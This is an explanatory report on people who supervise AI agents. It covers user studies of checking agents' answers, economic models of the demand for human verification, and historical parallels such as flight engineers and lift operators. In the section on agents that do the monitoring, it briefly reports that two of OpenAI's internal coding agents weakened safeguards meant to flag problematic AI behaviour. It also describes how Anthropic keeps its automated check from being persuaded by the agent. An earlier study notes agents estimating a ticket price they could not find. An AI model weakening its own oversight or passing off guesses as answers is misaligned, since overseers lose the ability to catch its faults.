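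Participants in the first study supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts failed. In six of them the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer.

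The second study tested three displays for summarising a finished task. Participants identified 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them.

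For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display that linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants used either this display or the ordinary record of steps to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify an error with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary record, though with so few people the difference could be chance.

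Overall accuracy rose slightly with the new display, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 (73 percent) to 37 (77 percent). But the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came from no longer rejecting correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 out of 7 to 4.8 with the new display. An employer who measured only speed and confidence would conclude that the new display had improved checking.

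Many participants in the third study checked the agent's answer by redoing the task in their own browser. This is reliable, but it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save, and several participants said they wouldn't make the effort in everyday life. Programmers have an advantage because they can run tests on code. Osmani describes a shift from verification by a person to evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. Passing tests are useful evidence only if they cover what matters, and the agent may have written them.

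People also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw a result. Some added items to a food order after seeing the menu, and one accepted five of six recipes as good enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore expect human review to remain important even as agents improve. Their point applies best to work that depends on personal preference, and less to requirements a company can usually write down, such as that its website must not charge anyone twice.

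### Knowing enough to catch a mistake

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, expertise made the most difference after something had gone wrong. In those sessions, novices reached a verified success 4 percent of the time and gave up 19 percent of the time, while experts reached one 15 percent of the time and gave up 5 to 7 percent of the time. Occupation mattered less. Across all sessions, people in management had a verified success rate of about 37 percent, compared with 34 percent for software engineers.

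Anthropic judged expertise from the conversations, by whether users gave precise instructions, asked for verification and corrected the agent's mistakes. Someone who rescues a failing session is therefore more likely to count as an expert, which makes the link between expertise and success partly circular. The results for managers may also reflect easier tasks. Still, the results suggest that a good supervisor of agents needs to understand the problem but doesn't always need to be a programmer.

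In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether people acquire that understanding while using AI. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67 percent. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant.

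The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. Some participants who asked the assistant about concepts or had it explain the code learned well, while those who let it write everything generally did not. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so more motivated learners may have asked better questions. The experiment covered a single short session with a chat assistant, so it does not show what happens to a programmer who works with agents for years. It does suggest that producing working code is no longer good evidence that a beginner can check it.

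### Agents that do the monitoring

Training a large AI model can use thousands of chips for weeks. Researchers have to watch for failed hardware, sudden jumps in the model's error rate and other signs of trouble, much as operators watch a chemical plant. They increasingly give this job to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), a follow-up to its September report, estimates that from August 1 to October 18 agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs without human help, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

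The difference fits the history of the flight engineer, whose job was also largely to compare readings with known limits. Even an imperfect agent may do this better than a tired researcher. But OpenAI's figure does not separate missed faults from false alarms, and a missed fault in a long training run could waste a lot of money. A failure rate of one in five is also a reason to have someone on call.

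Agents are improving quickly at other work too. In October they completed, without human intervention, 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers assign. It reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of this length over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

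Automation has also reached the people who troubleshoot failures. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In November OpenAI described a system in which agents investigate why ChatGPT has slowed down, put the diagnosis through an adversarial review and then work on a fix. Engineers previously did these investigations by hand.

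An agent that monitors other agents can fail in ways that a gauge cannot. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Anthropic tries to keep its automated check independent by showing it the user's messages and the agent's commands but hiding the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. The check can still miss a mistake that both models tend to make.

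Outsiders can rarely tell how independent such checks are. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 of them. Only six made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent before it acted, and four made clear whether the person or system checking the result was independent of the agent. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

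### A job, or part of one

Nobody has counted the people who supervise agents for a living. The US occupational classification, which dates from 2018, has no category for them, and most of them have another job title, such as software engineer. Someone who now spends most of the week checking agents' work has a supervisory job under the definition used here, but official statistics would show no change of occupation.

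The available evidence mostly describes reviewing AI work as a task within existing jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official employment records. They found that AI chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers, including reviewing AI output, but had no measurable effect on pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, before agents were in common use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, concludes that experiments support moving people towards specifying and verifying work, but that this shift is "barely visible in field labor-market data".

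Companies that use agents heavily report changes in hiring before changes in job titles. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. The companies are all customers of one AI developer, and interviewees may have been reluctant to tell a supplier about layoffs. At Anthropic itself, junior positions have made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than specialist technical knowledge.

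Broader data also show fewer openings for beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could explain some of this. But young workers in other occupations exposed to AI also lost ground compared with colleagues in less exposed jobs at the same companies, which is harder to attribute to a slump in the technology industry.

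Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) examined résumés and job postings from about 285,000 US companies. They counted a company as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for people to integrate the technology into its business. Junior employment at these companies then fell relative to other companies, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Senior employment continued to grow. The adopters may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not observe, and most of the data come from before agents could do a day's work.

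Job postings of this kind show that companies want people to install and organise AI systems, which is a different job from checking output all day. When companies need more checking, they seem to give it to experienced staff who already know the product and can take responsibility for mistakes. Beginners who might once have learned the product by fixing small faults now compete with agents for that work.

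## Economic models of the demand for human checking

Companies that use AI agents heavily seem to need more checking, yet they hire fewer of the beginners who might learn to do it. Economists have recently built models that could explain this, but the models lead to different conclusions about whether checking will last as paid work. They differ mainly in their central obstacle: the limited time of experts, the cost of maintaining their skill, the difficulty of motivating them, or the number of people who qualify for the job.

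### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs a machine to do a task with what it costs a person to check the result. An employer automates a task when the machine can do it for less than a human wage. The employer pays for a check only if it costs less than a set budget, which depends on what the task is worth and how much of the damage from a mistake the employer would have to bear. In the simplified version of the model,

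cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

Computing power here includes the knowledge that AI developers have accumulated. The time it takes for mistakes to show varies enormously. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a new company was a good investment. Experience helps because an expert can often recognise a bad result before it does damage.

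Suppose an expert's wage is $100, experience is 10 units and the budget for a check is $50. The employer can then afford to check any task whose mistakes show within five months. If experience falls to 5 units, the limit drops to two and a half months. Unlike a profession's experience, computing power can be doubled by buying more chips, and each doubling halves the cost of automating every task.

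The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program with a clear purpose |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | An investment strategy whose losses may take years to appear |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Deciding what kind of company to found |

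As computing gets cheaper, tasks move out of the bottom two zones. Tasks that people can afford to check become safe industrial work. The rest enter the runaway risk zone, where employers use AI without adequate checks because they keep the savings while others bear part of the damage.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification will become the scarce resource in the economy, and that people who can verify AI's work and accept liability for it will earn a great deal. But they do not forecast many checking jobs. They describe the verifiers as a shrinking and overstretched layer, and in the runaway risk zone employers respond to the scarcity by leaving AI's work unchecked.

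They also think the present arrangement, in which people supervise AI, is unstable. One reason is what they call the missing junior loop. People build experience by doing ordinary work, which is the work that AI takes over first. In the model, experience settles at

experience = (time on ordinary work + time on simulated practice) ÷ rate of forgetting

If people spend 40 percent of their time on ordinary work and forget 10 percent of what they know each year, their experience settles at 4 units. If AI cuts the ordinary work to 10 percent of their time, experience settles at 1 unit, and every check costs four times as much at the same wage. To prevent this, somebody would have to pay for people to spend the 30 percent of their time that AI freed on simulated practice.

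The other reason is the codifier's curse. When an expert corrects an AI's mistake, the employer can record the correction and use it as training data, so experts gradually train the AI to work without them. Annotators are hired explicitly to do this. An expert who refuses gains little, because a colleague will probably sell the same knowledge. Catalini and colleagues describe this process at length but leave it out of the core of their model to keep the mathematics manageable.

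The equation for experience assumes that people learn from ordinary work and simulated practice but not from checking. In the model, a programmer who spent ten years finding faults in agents' code would steadily forget how to find them. That seems too pessimistic. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment with junior programmers, some of those who had the AI assistant explain its code learned well, so reviewing may replace part of the lost practice if people do it actively.

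### The objection to AI checking AI

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI can check other AI's work cheaply but will miss some of the same faults. The cost of AI checking falls with the cost of computing and will eventually undercut any human wage. But an agent and a checker trained on similar data will share blind spots, so the checker is likely to accept a plausible falsehood from the agent. The employer becomes more confident because AI has checked more of the work, while the faults that both systems miss accumulate. In the model, AI drifts away from what people want when people cannot check it, and using AI as the checker makes it drift much faster.

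Catalini and colleagues assume this number rather than estimate it. Shared blind spots reduce the value of a second check, but the employer has to compare the AI checker with the people who would otherwise do the job. Suppose an AI checker catches 90 percent of faults in general but only 50 percent of those made by an agent built on the same model. It is still a better choice than a person who catches 30 percent. Human errors also overlap with AI errors. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the automated check blocked far more commands than people did, and people caught fewer of the commands it missed than they would have if the two had failed independently.

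An employer can also measure the overlap in mistakes. Gan and Gan suggest testing people alone, the checker alone and the two together on the same cases, which shows how much each adds to the other. They point out that a second automated check can make a human reserve unnecessary, provided it still works when the usual one fails. The objection is strongest for work where nobody can establish the right answer, because an employer then can't measure shared mistakes.

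The model's weakest point is its definition of human verification. Catalini and colleagues count a check as human verification only as long as nobody can turn it into a measurement, and reclassify it as ordinary execution once a program can test for the fault. Human verification is therefore scarce partly by definition, and the model cannot show how much of it will be left. When Boeing's computers began comparing engine readings with their limits, the flight engineer's checking became something a computer could do rather than something scarce and valuable.

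The model's measure of danger also has a technical flaw. It subtracts the share of tasks that people can check from the share that AI can do. If AI can do 40 percent of tasks and people can check 60 percent, the result is negative and the model shows no drift, even if people can check only half of the tasks AI can do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from tasks that AI can do and people can't check, but their equation for drift uses the difference between the totals. They expect that difference and the risk to move together as AI improves.

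### When a better checker leaves people less able

Gan and Gan assume an organisation already has an automated checker that usually works but sometimes fails, leaving people to manage without it until it works again. In each period the organisation decides how much to spend on practice and training, weighing the cost against the harm from errors it would otherwise miss.

They measure the ability to find errors with an index from psychology called sensitivity. It records how far apart faulty and sound items appear to the person judging them, compared with the random variation in how items appear. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of the index add up:

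sensitivity² = baseline + skill + checker

In the middle case, the baseline is 0.25, which is what people could see without special training, and skill adds 2.46. The total is 2.71, and its square root, about 1.645, is how many units worse the average faulty item looks than the average sound one. The organisation wants to reject no more than 5 percent of sound items by mistake. On the standard bell curve, this means people must reject only items that look at least 1.645 units worse than the average sound one. The average faulty item falls at that cutoff, so people working unaided catch 50 percent of the faults.

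The checker adds 6.25, which raises the total to 8.96 and the sensitivity to 2.993. The average faulty item is now about 1.35 units past the threshold, and people catch 91 percent of faulty items.

The same arithmetic shows why the organisation has less reason to pay for skill. An extra unit of skill would raise unaided detection in this case from 50 to 61 percent, but with the checker working it would raise detection only from 91 to a little over 93 percent. If the checker contributed 16 instead of 6.25, the extra unit would add about a tenth of a percentage point. Training costs the same in each case, so while the checker works, training becomes a worse investment as the checker improves.

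Gan and Gan simulated what an organisation would do with checkers of three different strengths.

| Automated checker | Checker's contribution | Skill the organisation keeps | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
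| Strongest | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation gives up all routine practice and keeps only a little training. It catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. These results come from a simulation, and nobody has measured such failure rates in a real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, including a 15 percent loss of skill per period and a 3 percent chance per period that a working checker fails. The 21.5 percent figure also assumes that the checker fails after a long period of normal operation, when skill is at its lowest.

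The simulated organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every error it misses, yet it is still better off with a better checker. Over the long run, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the strongest checker and 15 percent with the weakest. But while the checker is unavailable, it misses 41.3 percent with the strongest and 23 percent with the weakest. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an error can do before the checker returns.

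A regulator could require the organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption. In the simulation, this would cost nothing extra with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps that much skill, but it would add about 15 percent to its costs with the strongest. A promise to retrain people after a failure is a poor substitute. If training takes four periods to have any effect and people lose 10 percent of their skill in each, an organisation that needs 1 unit of skill throughout has to start with 1.37.

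The organisation can also tolerate more false alarms. If it accepts a false alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5, detection with the strongest checker rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent at the start of a failure, even though the checker is no more skilled. In a hospital, that would mean recalling many more healthy patients.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that people and the checker contribute independent evidence. The radiologists in Agarwal and Moehring's experiment were looking at the same X-rays as the AI, so their evidence partly overlapped. People may also defer to the checker, in which case their skill adds little even while it works. Some tools instead make expertise more useful because only an expert can interpret their output, and improving such a tool could raise the return to training. Gan and Gan acknowledge these possibilities and describe tests for them.

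There is also little evidence yet for the mechanism. Polish researchers reported a decline in unaided detection in colonoscopy, which fits the model but could have other causes. The model's results bear on whether a supervisory job loses its skill, but are little help in predicting how many people will hold it, because an organisation with 2.46 units might employ ten checkers or a thousand.

### Paying people to watch a machine that is nearly always right

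Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School study a different difficulty in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). An employer usually can't see how carefully someone checks, so it has to base pay on the results.

Suppose that checking an item takes effort that a worker values at $1 and always reveals any fault, and that the employer rewards only caught faults. The worker will check only if the reward multiplied by the chance of a fault is at least $1. The reward must therefore be at least $10 when one item in ten is faulty, and at least $10,000 when one in ten thousand is.

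In this simple case the employer still pays an average of only $1 per item, because a larger reward is due less often. But a worker who takes two minutes per item would wait about 333 hours between rewards on average, and sometimes much longer. Few people could live on such irregular pay. A $10,000 reward would also tempt workers to create faults in order to find them.

If pay depends on whether the finished work is correct, as in the contracts Bastani and Cachon analyse, the employer's costs rise as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI makes one error in 10,000 items, a worker who approves everything without looking will be right 9,999 times in 10,000. Careful checking raises the chance that an item is correct by only one in 10,000, so the employer has to pay $10,000 per correct item to make $1 of effort worthwhile. The employer pays that sum for almost every item, including those that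 needed no correction. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a worker's pay rises linearly with the number of correct items, average pay must grow at least in proportion to one divided by the AI's error rate.

According to Wharton's business journal, Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon find that an employer in this position may delay or limit the use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The employer may do any of these even when careful people working with the best AI would produce better results. Supervisors lose their jobs if the employer relies on AI alone, and keep them under the other two choices only because the employer does not make full use of the best AI available.

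In earlier related work, Susan Athey and colleagues showed that a better AI can be bad for a firm if its employees then make less effort (explained in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*). It can therefore be worthwhile to let people keep the final decision, even if the AI would decide better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested a similar model on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Recruiters who had the better AI put in less effort and judged candidates less accurately.

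The worker's incentives may be even worse than Bastani and Cachon's argument implies. In the *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) model, a worker who finds a mistake has to redo the task, so a successful check creates more work.

### Planted errors, and what they cannot fix

The argument that attention becomes unaffordable is weakest here, because employers have a fairly simple remedy for the incentive problem. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of the work and paying workers a bonus for each one they catch. If the employer plants an error in one item in a hundred and pays $100 per catch, checking is worth $1 per item to the worker, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The employer pays about $1 per item, plus the cost of planting the errors.

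Planted mistakes have to look like real ones, or workers will search only for the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering some of the AI's correct answers or reusing mistakes that people caught in the past. Past mistakes are more realistic, but they will become less representative as newer models stop making them.

Other contracts may also soften the problem. Yin and colleagues show that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors vanish, but the minimum they can prove for more complicated schemes grows far more slowly. When the error rate falls from one in ten to one in ten thousand, that minimum rises fourfold for workers who don't mind risk, compared with a thousandfold under linear pay. They also assume that pay can never be negative, whereas a doctor who could lose a medical licence over a missed cancer has a reason to look carefully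 even without a bonus.

Planted errors can motivate people to check, but they don't make the checking worth paying for. If an undetected fault costs the employer $5,000, a reliable check is worth $500 when one item in ten is faulty and 50 cents when one in ten thousand is. At the lower error rate, an employer who pays $1 per check loses money even if the worker is perfectly conscientious. Falling error rates can therefore end a checking job even when workers stay motivated, unless the damage from each fault grows as faults become rarer.

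An AI that shows where it is likely to be wrong changes this calculation. Suppose 10,000 items contain ten faults, and the AI marks 100 items as doubtful, nine of which are faulty. About one marked item in eleven is faulty, so a reward of roughly $11 per catch is enough to motivate checking, and each check is worth about $450 to the employer. The 9,900 unmarked items contain only one fault, so nobody would pay to check them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Bastani and Cachon also prefer AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses over AI that is equally reliable at everything. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or correcting its output.

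*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, although showing them the prediction added almost nothing. Some checking jobs survive under that policy, but they cover a small and difficult part of the work.

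### Which part of the job the machine takes

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that from about 1980 accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. For inventory clerks, wages fell by 13 percent and employment rose by 175 percent.

Their explanation is that automation replaced different parts of the two jobs. Accounting software did filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with difficult reconciliations and other problems. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners did the tracking and pricing, which had been the skilled part, and left inventory clerks with counting and stocking. Many more people could do that work, so employers could hire more of them at lower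 pay.

Most models of automation assume that it reduces demand for workers, which lowers both pay and employment. Autor and Thompson also model its effect on the supply of qualified workers. When automation raises the expertise a job requires, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. When it lowers the expertise required, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. Automation still reduces demand, so a job that loses most of its tasks can shrink and pay less even if the remaining tasks are difficult.

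They tested the idea on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in an occupation's task descriptions was, reasoning that expert work needs uncommon words. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent and employment tended to fall.

A tool's effect on checking jobs depends on which items it removes. Software that reports clearly normal X-rays leaves radiologists with the difficult ones, which should support their pay but limit their number. If a tool instead found the subtle faults and left people to confirm that a web page looked right, more people could do the job and pay would probably fall. The same occupation can go through both changes. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon's inventory systems made warehouse work less skilled, and that its robots may now take over the physical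 tasks and leave fewer, more technical jobs.

The inventory clerks are a weaker example than they first seem. If cheaper labour alone explained the growth, a 13 percent fall in wages would have led employers to almost triple the number of clerks. Online shopping must also have increased demand a great deal. More broadly, the framework explains what happens after a machine takes a task but doesn't predict which task it will take. The data end before generative AI, and they record what jobs require rather than what people can still do, so they could show a job requiring more expertise every year even as the people who hold it get less practice.

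### Where the models disagree

Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to become more valuable as AI improves, while Gan and Gan expect skill to be worth less for as long as the automated checker works. Both can be right, because Catalini's team focuses mainly on AI that produces more work to check, and Gan and Gan on AI that does the checking. Researchers could use company records to see which effect is larger, by comparing spending on human review per unit of output before and after a company adopts a better agent, and separately before and after it adopts a better automated checker. The company would also have to record how many faults reached customers, since spending may fall either because checks are no longer needed or because needed checks are being skipped.

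The models also differ on liability. Catalini and colleagues want companies to bear more of the damage from unverified AI, because this would raise the budget for checking. Liability helps in Gan and Gan's simulations. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill, compared with 2.46 for one that bears all of it. But even under full liability, an organisation with the strongest checker catches only 21.5 percent of errors when the checker first fails. If the aim is to have competent people available at any moment, liability may not be enough, and a regulator may have to require a minimum level of skill. Regular unaided tests at companies before and after a change in liability law would show how much difference the law makes.

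Lost skill and lost motivation are harder to tell apart, because people miss more errors in either case. Gan and Gan propose giving an automated checker to teams in random order and testing them repeatedly without it. A separate random group would receive extra training. The design could also offer some people a large bonus for catching planted errors on the day of the test. If the bonus restored their performance at once, they would have lost motivation, as Bastani and Cachon's argument implies. If they tried hard and still missed the errors, they would have lost skill.

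Such an experiment would have to combine results from many people or wait several periods between tests. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items measures squared sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.8. In their middle case, the squared sensitivity of people who stopped practising would fall by about 0.37 in one period, less than half the standard error.

Pay data could help separate the other explanations if researchers could link each reviewer's earnings to the tasks they do and the error rate of the AI they supervise. If pay rose as the AI became more reliable while the work stayed equally difficult, that would support Bastani and Cachon. If it rose only where software had removed the easy items, that would support Autor and Thompson. If experts' pay rose generally wherever AI output grew faster than the number of experts, that would fit Catalini and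 colleagues best. Official statistics can't answer this because they don't identify people who supervise agents. The companies that sell and use agents hold many of the necessary records, but they have published little about how much they pay reviewers.

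## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six cases on five measures, though most cases lack data on at least one. The flight engineer and the airline pilot have separate rows because the flight engineer's job disappeared while the pilot's grew. "No figure" means that the studies and statistics described so far do not include one, though an airline or an AI company may well have it.

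| Job | Headcount | Supervision ratio | Pay | Unaided performance | Who insists on the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | Fell almost to zero | One engineer per aircraft until the job ended | No figure | No figure | Law for new designs until 1965, then union contracts |
| Airline pilot | Grew; top-grade US licences doubled from 1981 to 2000 | Two pilots per aircraft, unchanged | $226,600 median (2024) | Hand-flying held up better than navigation and fault-finding | Law, unions and technical need |
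| Control room operator | US chemical operators have declined since the mid-2000s, for unclear reasons | Hundreds of control loops per console | About $100,000 median in power (2023) | No figure | Law in nuclear plants, technical need elsewhere |
| Radiologist | Grew about 10 percent in a decade | Roughly 17 percent more scans each, 2018 to 2025 | $571,000 average (2025) | No figure over time | Payment rules and liability |
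| Robotaxi safety driver or remote assistant | About 70 assistants on duty at Waymo; no industry total | From one car per driver to about 43 per assistant | Little published | No figure | Technical need, and law in China |
| Annotator | Some generalists cut, specialists hired; no total | No figure | About $2 an hour for small tasks, $86 for specialists | No figure | AI developers, while the ratings are useful |
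| Reviewer of AI agents' work | No count | Six agent hours per employee hour at Anthropic (August 2026) | No figure | Programmers who learned with AI scored 50 percent on a quiz, against 67 without | Employers, who bear the cost of faults |

Five of the seven rows have no usable figure for unaided performance, more than for any other measure. Employers count their staff for the payroll, but they can find out how well people work without the machine only by switching it off. This makes it much easier to tell whether a job has lasted than whether its workers have lost skill.

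### Testing the explanations

A legal staffing minimum helps a job last, but it is also partly a sign that the job is still needed. Such a minimum explains well why reactor crews have lasted. US nuclear stations still had a shift technical advisor more than forty years after the NRC introduced the job as a temporary measure. The flight engineer's job was also required by law, but the FAA dropped the requirement for new designs after 17 years. Regulators tend to relax such rules once they believe the automation is good enough, as the NRC did when it approved three operators for twelve reactors.

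The high cost of a crash, which can kill hundreds of people, could explain why airlines still employ pilots, but not why they stopped employing flight engineers, who sat in the same cockpit. A worker's value to an employer in preventing failures depends on the cost of a failure multiplied by how much the worker reduces its likelihood. If a crash costs a billion dollars and a third crew member prevents one in every ten million flights, that person is worth $100 a flight. If the third crew member prevents no crashes, that value is zero however much a crash costs.

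The number of radiologists rose with the volume of scans, but the large increase in chatbot use after 2022 did not protect annotators in the same way. xAI laid off at least 500 generalist annotators in 2025. Medicare's payment rule gives radiologists something close to a fixed share of scans, whereas developers had never needed people to rate a fixed share of their models' output.

Radiologists also have many duties besides reading images, which makes their job harder to abolish than a single task. This does not explain why the shift technical advisor role survived, since it consisted only of checking and advising, although a senior operator could combine it with other work.

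The flight engineer fits the expectation that people will lose checking work fastest where a machine can easily check results, but mammography does not. It can take two years to learn whether a woman with a clear result had no cancer, yet the Swedish trial cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent. The researchers used one large trial to measure how often the whole method failed, so they did not need an easy way to check each scan. A screening programme can then apply the method to any number of women.

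Organised labour can delay the end of a job, as it did for the third crew member on some airlines' 737s. The people who rated Google's AI were also in a dispute with their employer, but more than 200 of them lost their jobs. Unlike the raters, the pilots could ground an airline and could be replaced only by other licensed pilots.

The table's seven rows are too few to separate six explanations. If each explanation either applies to a job or doesn't, there are 64 possible combinations, and seven rows can cover at most seven of them. Comparisons within one workplace are more informative because they hold more constant. The flight engineer and the copilot shared an aircraft, an employer and a regulator, but a computer could replace only the flight engineer. The 737s with two people on the flight deck differed from those with three mainly in the crews' contracts.

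These comparisons suggest that a supervisory job eventually ends if a machine can do the supervisor's work, and that laws and contracts mainly affect how long that takes. The volume of work affects how many people hold the job in the meantime. Radiology could still be a counterexample if payment rules keep radiologists reading scans for decades after software can do it better alone.

### The jobs that nobody studies

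The choice of cases may exaggerate how long supervisory jobs last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has noted that writers on automation often mention certain occupations in passing as examples, and a job can become a favourite example because it survived. Radiology is famous largely because Hinton predicted its end and was wrong. Researchers also have little reason to study a job that no longer exists. Robotaxis and data annotation, however, attract attention because the work is changing so fast, so the bias does not always favour jobs that last.

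The airline flight deck allows a rough correction, because we can list every job that existed there. Three of the five jobs on the flight deck of a large long-distance airliner in the late 1940s have disappeared.

Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) uses a much larger list that was not selected for occupations that survived. It traces the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010, including those that statisticians had renamed or merged with others. Only one, the lift operator, disappeared largely because of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32, such as boarding-house keepers, disappeared because demand fell, and five, such as telegraph operators, because their technology became obsolete.

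This is reassuring about occupations in general, but less so about supervisory jobs. An occupation that lost nine tenths of its workers would still count as surviving. The census categories are also broad. A historical U.S. Census Bureau table lists airplane pilots and navigators together, so the navigator's job could disappear without reducing the number of occupations.

Bessen says the count is low because automation nearly always takes over only some of an occupation's tasks. During the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew because cheaper cloth sold so well. A person whose whole job is to watch one machine has fewer tasks left if the watching is automated, so their position is more like the lift operator's than the weaver's.

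### How the lift operator's job ended

Lift operators lost their tasks one at a time. A lift engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog dates push buttons to 1892, electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in an office building in Dallas. Fox News, citing the broadcaster NPR, puts the invention of the automated lift in 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to get used to it. The 1900 and 1950 dates probably refer to different degrees of automation.

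*The Same as It Was*, in Elevator World, reports that lift operators stayed on partly because they still had essential work to do and partly because they made passengers feel safe. A historian quoted by Gizmodo recalls that people who stepped into a lift with no operator would often walk straight back out. This preference for a person later faded.

The operators also had a strong union. In September 1945, they tied up Manhattan with a strike (Freeman 2021, *Working Class New York*). Gizmodo reports that it kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes, and treats it as the turning point for automatic lifts. Such a strike shows how much a city depends on the workers, which gives landlords a reason to replace them. The union president estimated that New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963.

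### Chess players with computers

Chess is a cleaner test of whether a person can still improve the results of a machine that outperforms them, because no law or insurer requires a person to be involved. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player uses a chess program during the game. He wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

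Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, explain what such a team has to achieve. A player with a program may do better than the same player without one and still do worse than the program alone. The person adds something only if

team's result − better of (person alone, program alone) > 0

For some years, the teams seemed to pass this test. The most famous result came in June 2005, when two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help. They beat teams that included grandmasters and finished ahead of the powerful Hydra machines (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that human-computer teams outperformed both the best people and the best programs in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008.

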